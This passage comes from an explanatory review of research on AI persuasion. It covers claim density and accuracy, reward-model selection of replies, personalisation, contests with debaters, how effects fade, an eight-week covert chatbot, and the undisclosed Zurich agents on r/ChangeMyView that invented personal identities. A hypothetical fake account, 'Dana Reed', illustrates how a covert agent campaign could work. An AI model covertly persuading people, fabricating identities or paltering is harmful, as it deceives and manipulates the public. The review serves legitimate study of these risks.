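Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, which would include "Buses lose eleven minutes on the high street" but not "this town deserves better". They used GPT-4o for the counting, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information instruction and fewer than 10 under the others.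 Hackenburg and colleagues thought that producing claims this quickly could let models outdo even elite human persuaders, as models did in the 2026 contests with champion debaters.

Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. But the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also make a model's answers better organised or more confident. With only eight instructions to compare, the correlation between claims and persuasion was also very uncertain, at 0.76 with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

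Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested the same information instruction in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and got a different result. In two experiments with 19,145 people, on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants, it had no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. GPT-4.1 increased the share of people on its side by 17.1 percentage points with the plain instruction and by 12.7 with the information instruction, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors. For GPT-5, the figures were 20.4 and 11.0. Chen and colleagues report that the information instruction helped Claude and Grok, but in the first experiment the gain for each was less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

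The models followed the instruction, since their conversations contained more sources and numbers. Yet when GPT-5.2 rated 4,790 conversations for ten strategies, the use of explicit evidence showed no relation to how much people changed their views. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative, showed the strongest relation. But a chatbot may suggest that only to someone who has already begun to agree, in which case the call to action is a result of persuasion. Similarly, a model may cite more numbers when the other person is hard to persuade, which could hide an effect of evidence.

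The 2025 study covered far more issues, but Chen and colleagues tested newer models. Many Americans have already heard the figures on the minimum wage, so a few more may add little to an argument about it. Figures could add a great deal to an argument about an obscure question. Dana's operator could sensibly start by asking for an argument full of facts, but the instruction that works best for one model may work poorly for its successor.

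### Training, size and format

Developers usually train a model on a huge body of text (*pre-training*) and then adjust how it responds (*post-training*). Larger models generally use more computation in pre-training. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in this computation was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. Yet the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points that the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase.

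The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade, using two methods. The first trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, which had no detectable effect on persuasion. The second used a *reward model*, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

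The reward model made the openly available Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that commercial developers had already post-trained gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that choosing between them made little difference.

An operator who wants to avoid a company's safeguards may therefore be able to use a small model instead. But a reward model has to learn from tens of thousands of conversations in which somebody recorded the listener's stance before and after each one. A campaign can't collect such records just by posting in a forum, although it could use a reward model that somebody else trained.

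These effects come from conversations that averaged nine minutes. In the same study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message it had written. The difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. Dana's post is comparable to the single message until somebody replies to it.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also had a model with web search rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, which counted as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate too:

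| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Information instruction | +2.3 (all models) | −16 (March 2025 GPT-4o) |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations, Llama models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

Under the information instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. It also made many more claims, so a typical conversation would have contained nine or ten inaccurate ones instead of about two. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points, and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

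False claims look more like a by-product of producing so many claims than a source of extra persuasion. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasive effect did not increase. That is a weak test, since it amounts to one more false claim in forty. However, in all three experiments, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims.

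Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, sees this as good news for human rationality, because models persuade with evidence and argument, as people do, and psychological tricks matter less. He expects that if models sacrifice accuracy, people will stop trusting them and the models will become less persuasive.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that people would notice if a model was misleading them. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had a model argue either for it or against it. An ordinary version of GPT-4o that was allowed to lie raised belief by 11.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100 when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. The experiments had no control group, because in earlier work an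 unrelated chat had barely changed such beliefs. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the arguments as stronger and more informative than people who heard the case against it did, and their trust in AI rose at least as much.

Participants had not yet learned that the model had misled them. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, their belief fell below its starting point. The correction Stafford hopes for can therefore work, but on a forum someone would first have to spot the false claims and reach the people who had read them. People may also reveal more easily than models that they are arguing for something false. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people were significantly more persuasive when arguing for a true answer than for a false one, but models were not.

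Costello and colleagues then told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. False claims in support of conspiracies fell from 23% of the total to 6%, and the rise in belief shrank from 11.9 points to 4.6. Arguments against conspiracies remained about as persuasive. The rise in belief shrank partly because the model, despite its instructions, did not argue for the theory in 15% of conversations. But even when it did, its effect was only 64% of what it had been.

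The remaining effect did not require false statements. A model can choose true facts that suggest a false conclusion, which is called *paltering*. An agent opposed to a bus lane could correctly report that shop takings fell after another town built one, and leave out that they fell just as much in towns without one. A fact-checker who checked each sentence separately would find no errors.

In a later experiment with newer models, those that made more false claims weren't more persuasive. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories, 41% of its claims were false and belief in them rose by 23 points. For Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the claims were false and belief rose by 16 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

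Truth made more difference to what people were willing to pass on. After a conversation arguing against the conspiracy, the share of people willing to post publicly against it rose by 22 percentage points. After a conversation arguing for it, the share willing to post in support rose by no more than 9 points with any of the four models, and none of those increases was statistically significant. These figures describe intentions, since nobody posted anything. Still, they suggest that a false argument can change readers' minds but spread poorly because those readers are wary of repeating it.

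### Tailoring the argument to the reader

An agent could also look through a reader's profile and write for that person. For example, a shopkeeper would get a post about deliveries and a young mother one about safer crossings. Researchers disagree about how much such *personalisation* adds, partly because they have compared different things.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone advertisements for people with opposite personalities, such as extraverts and introverts. In the first study, 120 people indicated which advertisement in each pair they found more effective. More extraverted people leaned towards the extravert version, and the same pattern appeared for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of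 political microtargeting*, reported that political advertisements were more persuasive when they matched people's personalities.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured people's stances on four policies. GPT-4 wrote each person a message that used either correct details about them, such as their age and party, incorrect details, or no details. On average, the correctly tailored messages moved people by 4.8 points, the wrongly tailored ones by 3.1 and the generic ones by 6.2. The difference between correctly tailored and generic messages was not significant, and using more personal details didn't make messages more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for customised messages over a generic one.

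These results conflict less than they seem to. The iPhone study compared the matching advertisement with one for the opposite personality, so its result could mean that a good match helps or that a bad match puts people off. Hackenburg and Margetts included a generic message, which was about twice as persuasive as a wrongly tailored one and no less persuasive than a correctly tailored one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found something similar for donation appeals. Wrongly personalised appeals did worst in both of its studies, while correctly personalised ones beat generic ones in only one.

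The debates by Salvi and colleagues produced the most famous figure in favour of personalisation. When GPT-4 knew six facts about its opponent, including age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing more with its side were 81.2% higher than in a debate between two people without such information. But this comparison changes two things at once, the debater and the information. GPT-4 without personal facts already had 21.9% higher odds than a human debater, so the facts themselves account for a factor of

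$$\frac{1.812}{1.219} \approx 1.49,$$

or about 49% higher odds. The original article called this difference significant. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues reported a calculation error and a corrected $p$-value of 0.07, with a 95% interval from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher. Personalisation may have helped a lot or not at all. A month later, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cited the 81.2% as a sign that personalisation is a "decisive factor".

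Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts, when a richer psychological profile might have worked, and that GPT-4 had barely tailored the messages. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the criticism about tailoring but defended their use of demographics. They argued that traits such as age and party strongly shape political attitudes and are available to real campaigns, while personality scores seldom are. They had also suggested that GPT-4 may represent the views of groups such as older Democrats crudely, so a message tailored to an older Democrat could come across as a stereotype.

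The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues gave models more information about each person. Depending on the method, models received the person's initial stance and written reasons for it, sometimes with nine further details. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. This counts against the idea that limited data explain the earlier null results, although the models still had no personality scores.

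An effect this small would also explain much of the disagreement. If stances have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the bus-lane experiment, detecting a difference of 0.43 points requires about 53,000 people per arm, or 19,000 if the analysis adjusts for their earlier stance. Smaller studies will usually miss the effect, and those that detect it will overestimate its size.

The comparison also leaves out some of the tailoring that happens in conversation, because a model without a profile can still respond to what the other person writes. If the shopkeeper tells Dana that his deliveries come at eight in the morning, the agent can write about those deliveries without having looked him up.

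## How far one agent moves one person

Researchers often judge a model's persuasiveness by comparing it with a human persuader's. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the experiments that made this comparison directly. Only seven of the 112 papers they screened met their criteria, and these supplied 12 estimates from 17,422 participants.

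On average, models and people were about equally persuasive. The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, the difference is half a point, and the interval runs from 1.2 points in favour of people to 2.3 in favour of models.

A near-zero difference between language models and people doesn't show how much either changed anyone's views. In one of the seven studies, Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote short messages about policies such as a public smoking ban. These messages typically moved support by 2 to 4 points out of 100, and messages by ordinary people did about as well.

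The pooled average also combines results that vary more than chance would explain. An estimated 76% of the variation between them was beyond what chance would produce (the $I^2$ statistic). Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the topic or the format (a conversation or a single message) explained this variation, but none made a significant difference on its own. A combined analysis accounted for 82% of the real differences between studies and suggested that models perform much better relative to people in conversation than in single messages. However, it fitted six coefficients to 12 estimates, and it also implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting noise.

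These findings all concern earlier models, since the search for studies ended in May 2025 and the newest model it found was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some earlier research had found models no more persuasive than standard campaign methods, but the seven newer models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Advertisements are a fairly weak comparison, since the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

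### Contests with debaters and canvassers

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran contests between newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and much stronger human opponents. They preregistered all four experiments, recording their plans before collecting data. Three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions, and the fourth measured donations.

The weakest opponents were 132 ordinary crowd workers. Another 87 had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

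Afterwards, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool and tried again. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

| Human persuader | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
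| Crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points. The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, where the AI was 6.0 points ahead of them before coaching. Coaching led them to write longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of about one point could be due to chance.

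Hackenburg and colleagues also found no clear evidence that any individual person was more persuasive than the AI. They estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, and the highest was 9.9 points, four below the AI's average. Their method pulls extreme scores towards the group average. Without that step, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance. Among people who had opposed the policy beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

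Opinions about candidates may be harder to move than opinions about policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which a chatbot argued for a presidential candidate. In the American trials, about six minutes of conversation moved support by nearly four points out of 100.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a slower version of the AI that wrote shorter replies. Normally the AI answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. For the slower version, the software delayed each reply by about 92 seconds, and the researchers adjusted the instructions daily to keep the average length close to the debaters'. These changes reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

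The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, which fits the earlier evidence that models persuade by supplying a lot of information. But the handicap changed both speed and length, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. People also kept talking to the slower AI for 6.4 turns on average, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. As a result, the AI wrote roughly 350 words per conversation and the debaters wrote 280, so the tie doesn't quite show that the two were equally persuasive per word.

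### Donations

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers about the charity Save the Children, and could then give it any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers' firm had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated also gave more.

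For this task, the researchers told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, because this had worked in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In those experiments, conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. The donation result may not carry over to a monthly direct debit, because a pound that someone has just received for taking part in a study is easy to give away.

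Other donation experiments have found no effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people discussed a donation with an AI adviser, discussed it with a human adviser, or decided without advice. Participants found the AI advisers more convincing and trustworthy than the human ones, and the AI advisers gave more facts, but donations did not differ between the groups. Helping someone decide whether to donate is a different task from trying to raise money. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar difference: models clearly affected people's positions when told to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they only gave information.

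### What this implies for a short post

Dana Reed's account resembles the handicapped AI more than the fast one. A neighbour who answered every comment within a second, with 300 words, would soon look odd, and participants in the contests rated the handicapped AI as more human-like, by 7.5 points out of 100. An operator who wants the account to pass for a person therefore has to give up much of the AI's advantage over the debaters.

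A short post also has room for very little information. The handicapped AI made about 12 claims in about six messages, or two per message. Dana's post makes three, about the eleven minutes, the time a lane would save and the road behind the shops. The operator can probably expect each post to be closer to what a well-prepared human would write. The operator would gain mainly from the number of posts. The 43 coached debaters held 1,081 conversations in total, while an agent could answer every commenter in the town's group on the same evening.

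The contests did not test single posts. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved people 41% and 52% more than 200-word messages did. Those differences were 2.9 and 3.6 points, so the messages must have moved people by about seven points. Argyle and colleagues found that conversation added little to the effect of a single generic message. If so, a post loses even less by not being a conversation. The five-point effect assumed for Dana's post lies between the 2 to 4 points for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the seven points for the later models. But participants in those studies had agreed to read the text, whereas a member of the town's group may stop after the first line.

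Suppose eight of Dana's 120 readers reply, and the conversations that follow move them 9.7 points each, about as much as a coached debater or the handicapped AI would. The other 112 only read the post and move five points each. The total is $8\times 9.7+112\times 5\approx 638$ points, including 78 from the conversations. Making the agent twice as good in conversation would add 78 points, while doubling the number of readers, with the same reply rate, would add 638.

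### How much remains after weeks or months

Most of the shift had disappeared five to ten months after the 2026 contests. The AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), or 14% of its original size. For the human persuaders, 5% of the effect remained, and the remaining 0.4 points were indistinguishable from zero.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign in the follow-up that the effects of long, rapid messages faded faster, though they had some reason to expect this. Such messages may leave a reader less time to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster. However, the follow-up was not preregistered, and about three in ten of the original participants did not answer.

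The effect seems to fade fastest at the start. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o's effect shrank by about 60% in the first month. To get from the remaining 40% to 14% of the original effect after ten months, it would have to shrink by only about 11% a month. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and different participants, but it suggests that a minority of people keep their new view, or that many people keep a small part of it. On these figures, a five-point shift from Dana's post would shrink to about two points by a council vote six weeks later.

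The effect on donations faded even more. When participants received another £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

Confidence is separate from stance, since someone can stay opposed to a bus lane while becoming less sure of their view. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports conversations in which a model tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that a model could raise it. It may therefore be easier for an agent to make opponents doubt their view than to make supporters more committed.

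An operator could try to offset the fading of the persuasive effect by posting repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

### Eight weeks with a covert chatbot

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion over a longer period. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A control group used an ordinary chatbot. The third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

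Eight weeks of covert arguments from a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, the covert arguments would move attitudes by less than one point and the open conversation by nine, the latter broadly in line with other experiments.

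The covert effect is so small that it is hard to distinguish from zero. With three equal groups and a correlation of 0.8 between the earlier and later measures of attitudes, an experiment of this size has a margin of error of about ±0.05 standard deviations. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from zero to more than twice the estimate. Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of the effect of the open conversation.

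This small average has at least two possible explanations. The covert arguments may have been weak, or they may have been good but rare because most people seldom mentioned the policy. The table shows how strong the arguments must have been if the topic came up with a given share of users and the chatbot had no effect on the rest.

| Share of users with whom the topic came up | Average effect on those users (standard deviations) | Compared with one open conversation |
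|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.068 | 19% |
| 25% | 0.136 | 38% |
| 10% | 0.340 | 94% |

The experiment's abstract does not report how often the policy came up, so it is unclear how strong the covert arguments were. They were very weak if everybody discussed the policy, but nearly as strong as an open conversation if one user in ten did.

Both explanations are plausible. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets could easily go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy. When the topic did come up, the chatbot had to argue without appearing to, perhaps by adding a sentence or two to an answer to another question. Such an answer may not differ much from the plain information that had no detectable effect in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*.

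The effects of the covert arguments may also have faded, because some of the arguments would have been weeks old by the end. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade. If a covert argument initially had as strong an effect as an open conversation, and 40% of that effect remained a month later, the remaining effect would be 0.144 standard deviations. The chatbot would then have needed to reach about 24% of users to produce the observed average.

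Researchers could separate these explanations by varying exposure and style independently. For example, the chatbot could raise the policy once a week with a random half of its users, arguing openly with some of them and covertly with others. Researchers could then compare the two styles among people who had received the same number of arguments.

### Chosen and unchosen exposure

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive AI poses to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation. Survey experiments come close to forcing participants into one, since the researcher chooses the topic and the side the model argues for, and pays participants to stay.

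This is a strong argument against applying a 13-point effect to a whole electorate, but it doesn't cast doubt on the effect among people who had the conversation. Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. The survey experiments measure acceptance, while the eight-week experiment measures receiving and accepting together.

Several researchers think reception is the bigger obstacle. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, one of the researchers behind the election experiments, considers getting people to engage with a bot "a high bar to clear". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part and attention the difficult one. The Chinese outlet Huxiu, discussing a *Science* news feature in *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), mentions that only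 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI, though this figure is second-hand. If those 73 each moved by 13 points, the average shift across all 8,000 would be 0.12 points.

The cost of getting people's attention also limits how much a campaign can save by using a model. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. This saving is useful, but much smaller than the low cost of generating text would suggest.

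People who seek out a conversation may also respond differently from people who would avoid it. They may be unusually open to argument, or they may already agree and so can't be persuaded much further. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over people held in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, but everyone in those 49 subgroups had volunteered for a study.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies do not translate into persuasion in the real world, where he finds no evidence of them. This lack of evidence is weaker support than it may seem, because a covert effect of one percentage point would be very hard to detect in an election result. An effect of that size would be about as large as that of political advertising, on which campaigns spend a great deal.

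### From a private chatbot to a public account

The eight-week experiment is better evidence about chatbots that people consult in private than about accounts like Dana Reed's. The chatbot had to wait for its user to raise the policy. An injected agent can choose the topic and post about it every morning, and the platform can show the posts to people who never asked about it. This unchosen exposure removes one cause of rare contact but may introduce another, because a reader can scroll past a post in a second, while someone who has asked a chatbot a question will usually read the answer.

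A post about a bus lane is also openly an argument, but the operator hides who wrote it and why. The covert chatbot had to disguise the argument itself, which probably weakened it. Dana's agent doesn't have to do this, so an open conversation may be the better comparison on this point, even though the account is fake.

An agent that poses as a person may be less persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, and many had described its opinions as fixed, so participants may have seen no point in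 arguing with it.

PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* raises the related concern that arguments may seem more neutral when a study tells participants they are talking to an AI. Both points suggest that results from labelled chatbots overstate how much the same text would persuade people under a human name. The label can't account for the whole effect, because the AI in the 2026 contests moved participants by about 13 points even though nobody told them whether their partner was human.

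The extra objections can also influence other people when they are made in public. If a shopkeeper tells the agent Dana Reed in the town's group that it is wrong about deliveries, everyone following the thread can read his objection and the agent's answer, and either may change their minds. Nobody else reads the exchange when he raises the same objection with a chatbot.

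## Covert agents in live online forums

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had agents post comments on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where posters award deltas to comments that change their views. The forum has almost four million members, and the researchers told none of them. Unlike volunteers in a survey, the people the agents answered had chosen their own topics and received no payment for reading the replies. The researchers have kept their names secret and never published a full paper. Their results survive in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*

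### From a new post to a reply

The program first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models might lack. It randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three arms, balancing the arms by topic and reading difficulty. In the generic arm, the models received only the post. In the personalised arm, another model first used up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments to guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the replies in both of these arms. The replies in the community-style arm came from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had earned deltas.

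The models wrote 16 drafts for each post. Another model compared the drafts in pairs over four elimination rounds to choose one. A researcher checked the winning draft for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes.

The agents commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers then dropped every post that had since been deleted, which left 478.

| Source of the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
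|---|---|---|
| Personalised agent | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Generic agent | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| Community-style agent | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Human members | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

The researchers also compared these rates with those of individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised agent did better than 99% of them, and better than 98% of the "experts", who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

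Only the comparisons between the three agents are randomised. If each arm kept about 160 posts, the one-point gap between the personalised and generic agents has a margin of error of about eight points, far too wide to detect the small gains from personalisation seen in controlled studies. The community-style agent did about eight points worse than the generic one, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. Its training on successful comments may have made it less persuasive. Using only one model to write all 16 drafts may also have hurt its results by giving the judge less variety to choose from.

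### What the delta rates leave open

The agents' sixfold advantage over people is much less certain than the differences between the agents, because posts were not randomly assigned to human commenters. The human rate covers direct replies to a post and credits each reply with any delta awarded in the discussion below it, which favors people. But members choose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, and many of their comments may get no attention from the poster.

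Human commenters have a much higher success rate among comments that the poster responded to. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) counted 38,165 deltas among 3,690,687 comments on social and political posts, or about 1%. Another 504,550 comments received a reply from the poster but no delta, so the rate among comments that received either is about 7%. An agent that always replies early and at length may do well partly because posters are more likely to engage with it. The Zurich researchers report that their results held when they adjusted for the time between post and comment, so speed alone can't explain the gap. They mention no adjustment for length.

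Another weakness is that 55% of the posts were deleted, and posters who remained unconvinced may have been more likely to delete. In the worst case, if none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta and deletions were equally common in each arm, the rates for the personalised, generic and community-style agents would fall to about 8%, 8% and 4%. Those are still above the human rate of 3%, which might also fall if the researchers counted deleted posts in the same way.

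A more basic problem is that every post in the experiment received a comment from an agent, so there is no way to tell from the delta rate how many posters would have changed their minds without one. Suppose an agent comments on 100 posts and earns 17 deltas, but ten of those 17 posters would have changed their minds an hour later anyway, when a human member made the same point. The agent then changed the outcome for only seven people. To measure the agents' persuasive effect, the researchers would have needed to leave a random set of posts without agent comments and record all the posters' stances afterwards.

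It is also hard to tell how much a poster who awards a delta has changed their mind. In a discussion reproduced in the extended abstract, a poster wants higher pay for teachers of subjects that schools struggle to staff. Someone replies that this would breed resentment among colleagues, and the poster awards a delta, thanking them for raising factors the poster had ignored. The poster may still favour the policy. On the other hand, *Change My View?* (2026) argues that deltas almost certainly understate smaller changes of view, because each is a yes-or-no signal from one person. We therefore can't convert a rate of 17% into points on a stance scale, or even be sure whether it overstates or understates how often people changed their views.

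The posters had also asked people to argue with them. A shopkeeper who writes "change my view: the bus lane will ruin the high street" is much more likely to be persuaded than one who comes across Dana Reed's post by chance. Nobody measured whether the posters kept their new views, or whether other readers changed theirs. The agents' comments earned more than 10,000 karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, which shows that other members saw and liked them, but some members may have upvoted comments they already agreed with.

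The experiment also did not test long conversations or groups of agents working in the same discussion. A public archive contains 1,532 of the agents' comments, spread over 1,515 discussions. The agents therefore seldom returned to answer objections, even though *Winning Arguments* (2016) found that some back-and-forth with the poster was associated with a higher chance of success. Two or more agents almost never appeared in the same discussion, so they created little apparent consensus.

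### Why the press reported a lower rate

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. This is about half the average rate in the extended abstract because the two figures cover different sets of comments. If the arms were equal in size, the abstract's rates imply about 70 deltas on the 478 posts that survived. That leaves about 67 deltas for the other 1,300 or so comments, a rate of about 5%.

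Some of those comments were on posts that later disappeared, and others may never have been visible. According to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), the researchers started with 34 accounts, and Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within the first two weeks. Other users can't see what a shadow-banned account posts, so its comments can't earn deltas. Follow-up replies probably explain little of the difference, since the archive has almost exactly one comment per discussion.

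The 7.7% rate is a better guide to what an operator's campaign would achieve, because it includes comments that failed to reach anyone. The higher rate is closer to the rate for comments that stayed visible under posts their authors kept.

The shadow bans also qualify the researchers' claim that members of the forum never raised the concern that AI had written the comments. That may be true, but Reddit had already hidden most of the accounts. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer as saying that the company detected many of them, and notes that nobody has explained why 13 remained. Those 13 posted about 10 to 15 times a day, in a forum that averages 7,000 posts a day.

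### Arguments and invented speakers

One account argued that talk of "men vs women" harms vulnerable people, and claimed to have seen the damage first-hand while working at a domestic violence shelter. (404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces the comment.) Another comment argued that the size of the United States is no obstacle to public transport, because China and Russia have excellent railways across huge territories. Unlike the claim about railways, which readers can check without knowing who made it, the claim about the shelter depends on the word of someone who doesn't exist.

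Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a Llama model to label how the agents used identity in all 1,532 archived comments. The model found some use of identity in 67% of them. In 43%, it found that the agent claimed in the first person, always falsely, to belong to a social group, have a certain job or have lived through something.

The 67% also includes comments that refer to the other person's characteristics, which Jaidka and Ahmed call *identity targeting*. The model applied this label to 46% of the comments. It seems to have done so rather loosely, because the published examples include one comment that mentions teenagers and another that mentions American tourists, with no sign that the poster was either. Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 100 cases to check the identity labels and found no systematic errors, but the 43% is probably still the more informative figure.

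Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 75% of the agents' comments appealed to outside sources such as laws or research, while 65% appealed to personal experience. In earlier studies of human comments on the forum, most comments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. They interpret this difference as characteristic of the agents, but the human comments came from other discussions, so differences in topic may explain part of it. Disagreement appeared in 93% of the agents' comments, but the forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the post, so this rate is weak evidence about the agents' tactics.

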